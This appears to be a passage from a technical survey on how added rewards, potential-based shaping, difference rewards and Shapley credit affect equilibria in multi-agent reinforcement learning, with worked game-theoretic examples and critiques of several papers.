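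Deep learning experiments suggest that potentials affect policy-gradient agents in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a single-agent study, notes that the theory leaves out practical matters such as the choice of function approximator and exploration method. The clearest multi-agent evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who used an image-based potential in simulated football. They trained teams of eleven with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a critic, for about 28 million steps, with a reward only when a team scored.

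Against the harder scripted opponent, agents trained without shaping stopped improving after about 15 million steps. One player dribbled toward the goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner. The agents trained with the image-based potential learned to keep a formation and pass, and won more often. A simpler potential, based on how dangerous each ball position was in matches at the 2018 World Cup, didn't help the agents escape the dribbling strategy. When Ma and colleagues kept a single description throughout training, the team's style reflected it. A description of attacking play led to more shots, and one of dribbling led to more completed passes.

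The exact gradient would be the same in all these runs, so the differences must come from sampling noise, the critic or exploration. Ma and colleagues didn't test these separately. The critic is a plausible cause, because the similarity between an image and a sentence is a complicated function of the state, and a critic may need a long time to learn to subtract it. The potential in *MARS-RA* (2026) may be even harder to learn. It is based on scores for how much each agent contributes to the team, and these change during training, so the critic has to keep adjusting.

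## How other added rewards create and remove equilibria

When added rewards don't cancel, an agent can collect more of them under one policy than under another. If the difference exceeds the task reward the agent would lose by switching, the agent gains a reason to deviate, and an old equilibrium disappears. The difference can also remove a reason to deviate and so create an equilibrium the original game didn't have.

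### Agents that learned to mismatch

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in the coordination game. They trained some agents with potentials and others with plain bonuses: 5 for entering the start state s1, 10 for entering s2, where the agents have to match, and 30 for entering s5, the state after a mismatch. The agents with plain bonuses kept them when they left the states. These agents learned to mismatch, although this gave each of them a task reward of −10.

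The table omits the bonus for s1, which the agents collect equally often whatever they do.

| Outcome | Original return | Bonuses | Return with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Mismatch | −10 | 40 | 30 |
| Safe branch | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the original game, an agent that switches from matching to mismatching loses 20. With the bonuses, it gains 10, so the two matching outcomes are no longer equilibria and mismatching becomes an equilibrium.

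The bonus for entering s2 is enough on its own to remove the safe equilibrium. Whatever mixed strategy agent 2 plays in s2, agent 1 has an action with an expected task reward of at least 0. With the bonus of 10, agent 1 can therefore get at least 10 from the risky branch, compared with 9 from the safe branch.

A plain bonus at s5 must exceed 20 to make agents prefer mismatches to matches, because it has to offset the difference between 10 and −10. The misleading potential that Devlin and Kudenko compared with these bonuses assigned only 15 to s5. A plain bonus of 15 would have made a mismatch worth 15 and a match worth 20, so the agents would still have had a reason to match. The two runs therefore differ in the size of the values assigned as well as in whether those values cancel. Devlin and Kudenko's explanation still holds, because a correctly implemented potential of 30 would not have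 created the new equilibrium either.

The same comparison works in any game. Let B_i(π) be the expected discounted sum of agent i's added rewards under the joint policy π. If agent i changes its policy from π_i to π'_i while the others keep theirs, its return in the shaped game changes by

[V_i(π'_i, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i)] + [B_i(π'_i, π_−i) − B_i(π_i, π_−i)],

with all values taken from the start state. The first bracket is what the agent gains or loses in the original game, and the second is the difference in bonuses. A joint policy is an equilibrium of the shaped game if this sum is zero or negative for every change an agent could make. For a switch from matching to mismatching, the sum is −20 + 30 = 10. With potential-based shaping, the second bracket is always zero.

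A bonus therefore only needs to be large relative to the first bracket, so a very small bonus can change the equilibria when an agent is nearly indifferent between two policies.

### A small bonus for mutual cooperation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.9, two Pavlov players, who cooperate only after a round in which both chose the same action, are not in equilibrium. Over the two rounds that a deviation affects, an agent gets 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 by cooperating and 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 by defecting and then following Pavlov again. Its best response is to defect in every round, which earns 5 and 1 alternately. This returns 5.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 31.05, which is about 1.05 more than the 30 from cooperating.

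Now suppose the designer adds a bonus b to each agent's reward in every round in which both cooperate. Cooperating for two rounds earns 1.9(3 + b), while defecting once still earns 5.9. Mutual Pavlov becomes an equilibrium when

1.9(3 + b) ≥ 5.9,

so b must be at least 0.105. A bonus of 0.11, less than 4% of the reward for mutual cooperation, is enough. The new equilibrium is also Markov perfect, for the same reasons as at a temptation of 4. With the bonus, the agents no longer need the second round of memory that Babes and colleagues considered necessary at a temptation of 5.

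If the agents play the dilemma only once, b must be at least 2, the difference between the payoffs of 5 and 3, to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In the repeated game, Pavlov's response to a defection already provides most of the incentive to cooperate, so the bonus only has to supply the remaining 0.2.

A bonus for mutual cooperation, however large, does not remove the equilibrium in which both agents always defect, because an agent that cooperates while its partner defects gets 0 instead of 1 and never collects the bonus. The designer has added a better equilibrium, but the agents might still settle on the worse one.

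### A bonus that matters only in repeated play

Rewarding an agent when its partner cooperates does not change any best response in the one-shot dilemma. In the repeated game, the same reward can change best responses because the agent's action in one round can affect what its partner does in later rounds.

Suppose each agent receives an extra g whenever the other cooperates. Two Pavlov players now earn 1.9(3 + g) over two rounds. An agent that defects once gets 5 + g in the first round, since its partner is still cooperating, and 1 in the second, when both defect. Cooperating is at least as good when

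5.7 + 1.9g ≥ 5.9 + g,

which means that g must be at least 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The g from the first round cancels, just as it would in a one-shot game. The g from the second round remains, because the agent loses it by provoking its partner.

With general payoffs, the smallest bonuses that make mutual Pavlov an equilibrium are

b = [(T − R) − γ(R − P)]/(1 + γ) and g = [(T − R) − γ(R − P)]/γ,

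whenever the expression in square brackets is positive. The table gives them for a temptation of 5.

| Discount factor | Smallest b | Smallest g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 18 |

As γ approaches zero, the required b approaches 2, the amount required in the one-shot game. The required g grows without limit because it works only through future rounds, which the agent weights less and less. A designer who checks a bonus only in the one-shot game would conclude that g is harmless at any size.

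### How a well-meant bonus can remove cooperation

Extra rewards can also remove good equilibria. With the temptation back at 4, mutual Pavlov is an equilibrium, because defecting once earns 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 over two rounds and cooperating earns 5.7. Suppose the designer adds d to each agent's reward for mutual defection, perhaps to avoid such low rewards early in training. Defecting once then earns 4.9 + 0.9d. When d exceeds 0.89, this is more than 5.7, and mutual Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium.

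This effect does not appear in the one-shot game. Mutual defection is now worth 1.9 and mutual cooperation is still worth 3, so the payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma with one equilibrium. In the repeated game, however, Pavlov players deter defection with a round of mutual defection, and the bonus makes that round a weaker punishment. Grim remains an equilibrium because it punishes a defection forever.

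A designer can remove mutual defection as an equilibrium by giving each agent a reward c for cooperating, whatever its partner does. With a temptation payoff of 5, the equilibria of the one-shot game depend on c as follows.

| Bonus for own cooperation | Equilibria of the one-shot dilemma |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both defect |
| Between 1 and 2 | One cooperates while the other defects, or both randomize |
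| Above 2 | Both cooperate |

An intermediate bonus removes the mutual-defection equilibrium but doesn't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. At c = 1.5, an agent facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Facing a cooperator, it gets 4.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it defects. In two of the three equilibria, one agent defects and the other cooperates, with task rewards of 5 and 0 respectively. In the third, each agent cooperates with probability 1/2 and gets an average task reward of 2.25.

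### Testing a proposed bonus

A designer can test whether a bonus is potential-based even if its formula doesn't look like a potential. Write the equation

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = F(s, s')

for every transition that can occur, with the potentials as the unknowns, and set Φ to zero in final states. If the equations have a solution, the bonus is potential-based and the equilibria stay the same. If they have none, the guarantee no longer applies. Each agent's bonus requires its own test, and a bonus that depends on the joint action must be the same for all joint actions that lead from s to the same s'.

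*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a result that makes these equations quick to solve. If play continues forever, γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, a bonus is potential-based exactly when, for each state, all routes from it have the same discounted total bonus. The designer can therefore follow any one route from each state, set Φ(s) to minus the discounted total bonus along it, and check whether the remaining transitions satisfy the equations.

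In the repeated dilemma, two agents that defect forever never collect the bonus b, so Φ(DD) must be 0. Two agents that cooperate forever collect b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b, so Φ(CC) must be −10b. A move from DD to CC would then have to add 0.9 × (−10b) − 0 = −9b, but it adds b, so no Φ meets all three conditions unless b is zero. The same is true of the bonus g.

Jenner and colleagues also describe a local test, which compares the bonuses collected on pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. For example, agents can get from CC to DD by cooperating once more and then both defecting, or by both defecting twice, but they collect b on only one of these routes. A single mismatch like this proves that the bonus isn't potential-based. If every pair matches, the bonus is potential-based, provided that any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later. The repeated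 dilemma meets this condition because any joint action can follow any other.

With γ = 1, the equation becomes Φ(s') − Φ(s) = F(s, s'). The potentials cancel around any closed loop, so the bonuses must sum to zero around every cycle. The simulated bicycle's bonus of 3 for moving forward and 0 for moving back breaks this rule, because each round trip collects 3. In games without loops, the bonuses along any two routes between the same states must have the same total. This is equivalent to the cycle rule if the second route is traveled backward and the signs of its bonuses are reversed. Devlin and Kudenko's plain bonuses break this requirement, since the agents collect 10 for a match, 40 for a mismatch and nothing on the safe branch.

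### What a failed test means

A bonus that fails the test may still have no effect in a particular game. In the repeated dilemma with a temptation of 5, bonuses of 0.05 and 0.11 for mutual cooperation both fail the test. But with the bonus of 0.05, cooperating for two rounds earns 1.9 × 3.05 = 5.795, which is less than 5.9, so mutual Pavlov still isn't an equilibrium. Some bonuses that fail the test never have any effect. For example, if a coin toss alone determines the next state, a bonus for heads isn't potential-based, but the agents can't do anything to collect it more often.

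Ng and colleagues' original proof that only potential-based shaping is safe for every task assumed that any transition might occur. Jenner and colleagues' converse theorem covers single-agent tasks in which the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as when a robot can't jump across a grid. It shows that only potential-based shaping is safe for every task with the remaining transitions, as long as those transitions allow for tasks in which the agent controls which of two possible next states it reaches. This condition excludes cases like the coin toss. Knowing that a game takes place on a grid therefore doesn't usually give the designer more safe bonuses to choose from, but knowing the task's rewards can, because the designer can then check whether a bonus is too small to matter.

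Checking whether a bonus changes a game's equilibria requires comparing the equilibria with and without it. Comparing the complete sets can be intractable, but checking one joint policy is much easier. The designer computes each agent's best response to the others' policies, with and without the bonus. A designer who cares about a few outcomes, such as mutual Pavlov and mutual defection, can check each of them this way.

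A rough bound is also available without solving the game. If an agent's bonus per step always lies between ℓ and h, the total discounted bonuses of any two policies differ by at most (h − ℓ)/(1 − γ). Every original equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the shaped game, with ε equal to this bound. For the bonus of 0.05, ε is 0.5.

The bound improves if the designer first subtracts any potential-based part, because that part has no effect on the equilibria. In the earlier example of mismatched discount factors (0.95 for learning and 1 for shaping), potentials between 0 and 10 produce added rewards from −10 to 10, which gives a useless bound of 400. Subtracting the correct shaping leaves added rewards between 0 and 0.5 per step, and the bound falls to 10. Jenner and colleagues prove that in a finite game any added reward splits into a potential-based part and a remainder with the smallest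 possible sum of squares, so a designer can compute this split.

### Paying for a chosen outcome

Bonuses can change equilibria by accident, but a designer can also choose them to produce a particular outcome. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study how much this costs an outside party that cannot change the rules, forbid actions or impose fines. The party can only promise extra payments that depend on what the agents do, and the agents must believe the promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies, not that they play an equilibrium. A strategy is dominated if another strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

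In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service. An agent alone on a service gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same service, each gets half, which is 3 or 2. The game has two equilibria in which the agents choose different services and a third in which each picks the fast one with probability 0.8. The outside party promises agent 1 an extra 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose slow. The fast service is now better for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, whatever the other agent does. The agents therefore choose different services, so the party pays nothing.

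Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a k-implementation if it leads the agents to a desired outcome and costs at most k when they get there. For a single outcome of a finite game in which every agent has at least two strategies, they prove that the smallest possible k is the sum of the agents' gains from deviating. The proof rests on two observations:

- At the desired outcome, each agent must receive at least what it could gain by deviating, or it would deviate.
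- At all other outcomes, the promises can be as large as necessary, because the party never has to pay them.

The cost is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 5, mutual cooperation costs 2 per agent. The party must also promise slightly more than 1 to an agent that cooperates while its partner defects, so that neither agent defects out of fear that the other will. The party pays nothing on this second promise if both cooperate. The bonus b includes no such promise, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium under it.

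The same theorem gives the total reward that must be handed out to get mutual Pavlov in the repeated game. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a system administrator who runs the programs that users submit and can therefore see whole strategies, not just actions. If each agent submits one of the sixteen deterministic policies with one round of memory, the total is 1.05 per agent, which is what an agent would gain by deviating. The smallest b has the same discounted total, from 0.105 per round over an endless run, and an agent that always defects collects none of it. The smallest g has a larger total, about 2.2 per agent, because an agent that defects against Pavlov still collects g in every other round.

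The amount the party must pay depends on the rule against fines. If the party may also deduct from payoffs, it can fine an agent more than 2 for defecting against a cooperator and more than 1 for defecting against a defector. Cooperation then dominates, so the party neither pays nor collects anything.

The designer can end up paying promised rewards during training, even when the promises cost nothing in theory, because exploring agents sometimes trigger them. Suppose each agent in the service example chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes its intended action. Both agents pick the fast service in 4.75% of rounds and the slow one in another 4.75%, so the promises of 10 cost the designer 0.95 per round on average. If the designer removes exploration too early, the agents may never receive the promised rewards and so never learn from them.

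Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that deciding whether the party can implement at least one outcome from a given set within a budget is NP-hard, even with two agents. If agents have private information, some outcomes that are stable without payments are impossible to implement. In one example, an agent knows which of two games it is in, but the party sees only its action. The party wants action U in the first game and D in the second. Let x and y be the payments it promises for U and D when the other agent plays a certain action. The first game requires x to exceed y by at least 7, and the second requires y to exceed x by at least 1, so no promises satisfy both. A designer faces the same obstacle when an agent's reward can't depend on information that only the agent has.

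### Making one joint policy the only equilibrium

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of design to stochastic games. The designer chooses a joint policy, which may be random, and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes that policy the game's only Markov perfect equilibrium. The designer can also require the game's value to fall within a given range, but cannot change the transitions. The results cover two-player zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps.

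This is possible under two conditions. In every state and at every step, both players must randomize over the same number of actions. The permitted range must also include a value strictly between −HL and HL, where H is the number of steps and each reward must lie between −L and L.

The first condition, that both players mix the same number of actions, is needed for the equilibrium to be unique. Suppose player 1 mixes two actions and player 2 mixes three. Player 1 is willing to mix only if its two actions earn the same amount. Player 2 can always shift its three probabilities slightly while keeping those amounts equal. The shifted policy is part of another equilibrium, so the original one isn't unique. With equal numbers, the rewards can be chosen so that no such shift is possible. Every unused action must also earn strictly less than those in the mix.

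Wu and colleagues first solve an optimization problem for rewards that make all the actions a player uses in the target policy earn the same, and unused actions earn less by a small margin. The resulting game may still have other equilibria, so they add a very small random multiple of a game like rock-paper-scissors, built so that the target policy is its only equilibrium and its value is zero. With probability 1, this leaves the target as the only equilibrium. The cost approaches the lowest possible as the margins shrink. In a stochastic game, the constraints link each state's rewards to the equilibrium values of the states that follow. The method took about 10 seconds on a laptop for a one-shot game with 512 actions per player.

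Small changes to the rewards are sometimes enough to make a game fair without changing its equilibrium. In a simplified version of the hand game Morra, player 1 gets 2 if both players choose the first action, 4 if both choose the second and −3 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses the first action with probability 7/12, and player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. Wu and colleagues reduce this average loss to zero and keep the same equilibrium by raising the 2 to about 2.04 and each −3 to about −2.86, which changes the payoffs by a total of about 0.33.

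Wu and colleagues distinguish a one-time cost, which counts every change to the payoff table, from a "forever cost", which weights each change by how often the players trigger it in equilibrium. If the target doesn't involve randomization, the forever cost can be zero, because the designer can leave the payoff at the target alone and make every deviation from it worse. This works even if the target wasn't an equilibrium before, because the designer can lower payoffs in this setting, as with the fines in the dilemma.

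Designers may also have only a few reward values to choose from, such as win, draw and loss. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, study one-shot games under this restriction. In a two-player zero-sum game, three different values are necessary and sufficient to make a chosen pair of actions a strict equilibrium, one in which any deviation makes the deviating player worse off. Player 1 must get less if it deviates and more if player 2 deviates, so its payoff at the target must lie between two other values. In such a game, a strict equilibrium is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Players that use no-regret algorithms will therefore approach it on average, so the designer doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium they will reach.

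If the game doesn't have to be zero-sum, the designer can make each player's target action dominant using only two reward values, however many players there are. Each player receives the higher value for its target action and the lower value for any other, regardless of what the others do. Han and colleagues' algorithm finds the smallest total change to the rewards that makes every player's target action strictly dominant.

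In the one-shot dilemma with a temptation of 5 and whole-number rewards from 0 to 5, this change totals 10. Against a cooperator, each agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so these payoffs must change by a total of 3 before cooperating is better. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so these must change by a total of 2. If fractional rewards were allowed, any total above 6 would work, so there would be no smallest total.

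Han and colleagues acknowledge that mutual cooperation can be the only equilibrium even if cooperation isn't dominant for both agents. The designer can make cooperation dominant for agent 1 only, which takes a total reward change of 5, and make agent 2 prefer cooperation only when agent 1 cooperates, which takes a change of 3. Mutual cooperation is still the only equilibrium, and the total change falls from 10 to 8. The smaller change makes learning harder, though. If the designer lowers agent 2's reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2, agent 2 still does better by defecting until agent 1 cooperates more than half the time.

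## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team

When agents share a goal, a designer can give each of them the team's reward. Their incentives then match the goal, but no agent learns what it contributed. Suppose each of 100 agents adds 0 or 1 to the team's reward. If the other 99 choose at random, their total varies with a standard deviation of about 5, so an agent that raises its own contribution from 0 to 1 may well see the team's reward fall. A difference reward removes much of this noise by subtracting what the team would have earned without the agent. This preserves every equilibrium in a one-shot game, but it can remove equilibria in a stochastic game, because an agent's action may affect the amount subtracted later.

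Rewarding each agent only for its own results also reduces the noise, but it can put the agents in conflict. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011; first published in 2002) gives an example with six drivers and two routes between a pair of towns. With three drivers on each route, every trip has a cost of 83. When a new road links the two routes, the first driver to use it lowers their own cost from 83 to 81 but raises the total cost of the six trips by 26. Other drivers have similar reasons to switch, and in the new equilibrium every trip has a cost of 92.

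### The difference reward

Let u(a) be the team's reward when the agents take joint action a. The difference reward for agent i is

D_i(a) = u(a) − u(c_i, a_−i),

where c_i is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. Wolpert and Tumer call it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed.

For example, two robots can each photograph one of two sites. A photograph of site A is worth 5 to the team and one of site B is worth 1, but a second photograph of the same site adds nothing. The default action is to take no photograph.

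| Sites photographed | Team's reward | Robot 1's difference reward | Robot 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots at A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1 at A, robot 2 at B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Both robots at B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When both robots are at A, each has a difference reward of 0 because the team would still have earned 5 without it. If robot 2 moves to B, its difference reward and the team's reward both rise by 1.

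### Why the one-shot equilibria stay the same

These two changes are always equal in a one-shot game. Once the other agents have chosen their actions, the subtracted term is the same whatever agent i does, so it cancels when agent i compares two of its own actions. The difference reward is therefore a positive affine transformation of the team's reward, so it preserves every best response and every Nash equilibrium. This holds for any default action, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also notes, but the choice of default affects how much noise the subtraction removes.

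Garrido-Merchán points out that this also makes the difference-reward game an exact potential game, which means that when one agent alone changes its action, a single function shared by all agents changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. That function is the team's reward u, not the potential Φ(s) used in shaping.

If the agents change their actions one at a time, and only when this raises their own difference reward, every change also raises u. In a finite game they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. With difference rewards, the first driver's reward would fall by the full cost increase of 26, so the driver would stay off the new road. The traffic pattern in which each trip costs 83 is therefore an equilibrium again, and the jam in which each trip costs 92 no longer is. But the agents can still stop at a poor equilibrium if the team's reward has one.

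### When actions have later consequences

In a stochastic game, a designer can calculate a difference reward at every step. For example, suppose a team of two agents has a two-step task with no discounting. In the first step, agent 1 can carry a box, which earns the team a reward of 1, or repair a machine, which earns nothing yet. In the second step, agent 2 runs the machine, which earns 10 if it works. The default action is to stay idle.

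| Agent 1's first action | Team's return | Agent 1's difference rewards | Agent 2's difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the machine | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Carry the box | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Under the team's reward, agent 1 does best by repairing the machine. But by the second step the machine already works, so the team would earn 10 even if agent 1 were idle then. Agent 1 therefore gets no credit for the repair and prefers to carry the box, so the outcome in which the team earns 10 is no longer an equilibrium.

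The one-shot proof fails here because agent 1's earlier action helped determine the state, and the later subtracted terms depend on that state. Agent 1 therefore gains by keeping the amount the team could earn without it low.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) proves that difference rewards preserve the order of an agent's immediate rewards in every state. They do so in this example, where carrying the box in the first step earns 1 and repairing the machine earns 0 under either reward. But equilibria depend on returns over the whole episode. The paper's experiment avoids this problem because each episode has one step, in which 100 agents spread themselves over a beach with two competing objectives. Over 50 runs, agents with difference rewards found 16 of the 19 best trade-offs between the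 objectives, and agents with the team's reward found none.

One remedy is to do a separate run in which agent i always takes its default action and the others keep their policies, then subtract that whole run's return from the team's original return. The subtracted return, V(s_0, c_i, π_−i), doesn't depend on agent i's policy, so the equilibria from the start state stay the same. In the example, the team earns 0 without agent 1, so repairing is worth 10 and carrying is worth 1. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies this approach to agents that answer prompts together. It removes one agent, leaves the others and their way of working together unchanged, and subtracts the score they get. The approach requires an extra run for each agent.

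Wolpert and Tumer avoid the extra runs by setting everything that the agent's action affects later to a fixed value, usually zero, before calculating the subtracted term. In the example, this erases the working machine and the 10 it produces, so agent 1 gets full credit for the repair. The altered history may be physically impossible, but the proof requires only that it not depend on the agent's action. In practice, a designer often has to estimate what an action affects, and Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that the resulting rewards are "not exactly factored", meaning that they may not always rise and fall with the team's. Their rough estimates still worked well in simulated data networks, where routers that sent data along the lowest-cost path for their own traffic had costs up to 32% higher per packet than routers trained with these rewards.

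### Changing the gradient instead of the reward

Policy-gradient agents can use a counterfactual comparison without any change to their rewards. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA. It trains a critic to estimate Q(s, a), the team's expected return after joint action a in state s, and updates agent i's policy using

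A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | s) Q(s, b, a_−i).

The sum is the average return over agent i's possible actions b, with the others' actions held fixed. It doesn't depend on the action agent i actually took, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting it also usually makes individual updates less noisy. The game and its equilibria stay the same, although a change in noise can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

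COMA also gives agent 1 credit for the repair, because Q includes later rewards. If agent 1 repairs the machine half the time and carries the other half, its average Q-value is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, so repairing gets a credit of +4.5 and carrying gets −4.5.

This kind of average would not work as part of a reward. If the subtracted average always follows the agent's current policy, the expected reward is zero under every policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Foerster and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average only to estimate the gradient. In combat tasks from the video game StarCraft, their best agents were competitive with centralized controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

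In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), Castellini, Devlin and colleagues apply the subtraction to the reward at each step and then sum the results over the rest of the episode. They argue that this, too, leaves the average update unchanged. Their proof treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, but its later terms depend on states which that action affects. In the repair example, the true return favors repairing by 9, while their sum favors carrying by 1, so the update moves agent 1 toward the wrong action. The error matters only in tasks where an agent's actions change later subtracted terms. Subtracting only the current step's average from the full return would be correct. They report that their method outperformed other policy-gradient methods, especially with more agents.

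### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine counterfactuals with potential-based shaping in two ways:

- Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the team's reward and sets Φ_i(s) to the team's score in state s without agent i.
- Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) gives each agent its difference reward and adds shaping from a potential that the designer chooses.

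CaP preserves the original equilibria because the counterfactual enters the reward only as a potential. That potential changes as the other agents move, so the code has to store its value when the agents reach each state. The potential must also be zero at the end of the episode. In the repair example, the working machine has a potential of 10 for agent 1. Agent 1 receives this 10 when it repairs the machine and loses it at the next step, when the team earns its 10. Repairing is still worth 10 in total and carrying is still worth 1, but the credit for the repair arrives immediately.

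DRiP preserves the equilibria of the difference-reward game, which may not be those of the original game. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that there must be some task in which difference rewards change the equilibria, though they don't give an example. They recommend CaP when it matters that the original equilibria are guaranteed to be preserved, and DRiP otherwise.

In their first test, 100 agents on a beach with five sections could each stay put or move to a neighboring section. A section with x agents earns the team x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at x = 7. The best arrangement puts seven agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. An agent in one of the uncrowded sections contributes only about 0.03 of this, so it can learn very little from the team's reward.

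In the second test, four agents observed four points of interest on a grid. Only the best observation of each point counted toward the team's reward.

| Task | Main results over 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Beach, one step | DRiP learned 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. CaP beat the team's reward alone but not a well-chosen manual potential |
| Beach, five steps | DRiP did best. CaP beat both the team's reward alone and the manual potential |
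| 10 × 10 grid | DRiP did best. Difference rewards and individual rewards were about equal |
| 100 × 100 grid | DRiP scored 196% more than difference rewards alone, which did worse than individual rewards |

These experiments don't test what happens when difference rewards change the equilibria. In both tasks, an agent's moves don't affect where the others can go, and each agent chooses its action from its own position alone. An agent therefore can't influence the score the team would get without it, even over many steps. This means difference rewards preserve the equilibria, so the gaps in performance must come from how the agents learned.

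### Shapley credit

Difference rewards usually don't add up to the team's reward. When both robots photograph site A, the team earns 5 and each robot gets 0. The total can also exceed the team's reward. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 alone and agent 3 produces 1. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 11, either of them produces 8 with agent 3, and all three produce 14. Agents 1 and 2 each get a difference reward of 14 − 8 = 6 and agent 3 gets 14 − 11 = 3, for a total of 15.

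The Shapley value divides the 14 exactly. It imagines the team assembling one agent at a time and averages what each agent adds over all possible orders. Agent 1 adds 4 if it comes first, 7 if second and 6 if third, which averages to about 5.67. Agent 2 gets the same and agent 3 gets 2.67. In general, if v(C) is what a group C achieves while the other agents take their default actions, agent i's credit is

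φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all groups C that don't include agent i. There are 2^(n−1) such groups, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample of orders.

Shapley credit does not generally preserve the equilibria when agents receive it as a reward. With two agents, agent 1's credit is

φ_1(a) = ½[u(a_1, a_2) − u(c_1, a_2)] + ½[u(a_1, c_2) − u(c_1, c_2)].

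The first bracket is the difference reward. The second rewards agent 1 for what it would have achieved if agent 2 had taken its default action, even when agent 2 did something else. Suppose each agent can act or wait, and waiting is the default. The team earns 3 if one agent acts, 1 if both act and 0 if neither does.

| Joint action | Team's reward | Difference rewards | Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|
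| Both act | 1 | −2, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only agent 1 acts | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When each agent receives either the team's reward or a difference reward, one agent acting while the other waits is an equilibrium. With Shapley credit, an agent always earns more by acting than by waiting, so both act and the team gets 1 instead of 3.

No other way of dividing the reward fully solves this problem. For the general one-shot guarantee to hold, each agent's credit must be a positive multiple of u plus a term that depends only on the other agent's action. If the two credits must also sum to u, and u isn't just a function of a_1 plus a function of a_2, then each agent must get a fixed share of the team's reward, perhaps with a fixed transfer between them, regardless of who contributed what.

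Some recent papers make claims about Shapley credit that sound like equilibrium guarantees. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) calls the division "stable" when agents add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones. Stability here means that no subgroup could get more by leaving the team, but an agent might still gain by changing its action. If the signs in the last example are reversed, the team loses 3 if one agent acts and 1 if both do, and the condition for stability now holds. With the team's reward, both acting is an equilibrium, because an agent that stops alone increases the loss from 1 to 3. With Shapley credit, each agent loses 0.5 when both act and would lose nothing by waiting, so that equilibrium disappears. The change helps the team here, because neither agent now acts and nothing is lost.

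*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that Shapley credit preserves optimal policies, but only for a single agent, whose return it divides among time steps. That agent collects all the credits, so its total return stays the same. In a team, the credits go to different agents, each of which maximizes only its own share.

In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner directs several workers, and each worker's credit is the team's score minus the score without that worker. This is a difference reward, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value. Part of the planner's reward is proportional to the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. This part can favor a worse plan. If either of two workers could solve a task alone, both get zero credit, and the planner gets nothing from this part. A plan that needs both workers and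 succeeds only 60% of the time gives each of them an average credit of 0.6.

### Learned shares of the team's reward

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to divide a team's final reward among agents and time steps. They add each agent's share to the original reward and argue that this is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. However, their potential depends on the result of the whole episode, and at the end it equals the agent's entire share instead of zero. An agent with share w of a team return R therefore gets (1 + w)R. If its behavior affects w, it may prefer a half share of a return of 9, which gives it 13.5, to a one-fifth share of a return of 10, which gives it 12. In a simulated battle between five agents and six enemies, the method beat other ways of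 dividing the final reward, but not the detailed rewards built into the game.

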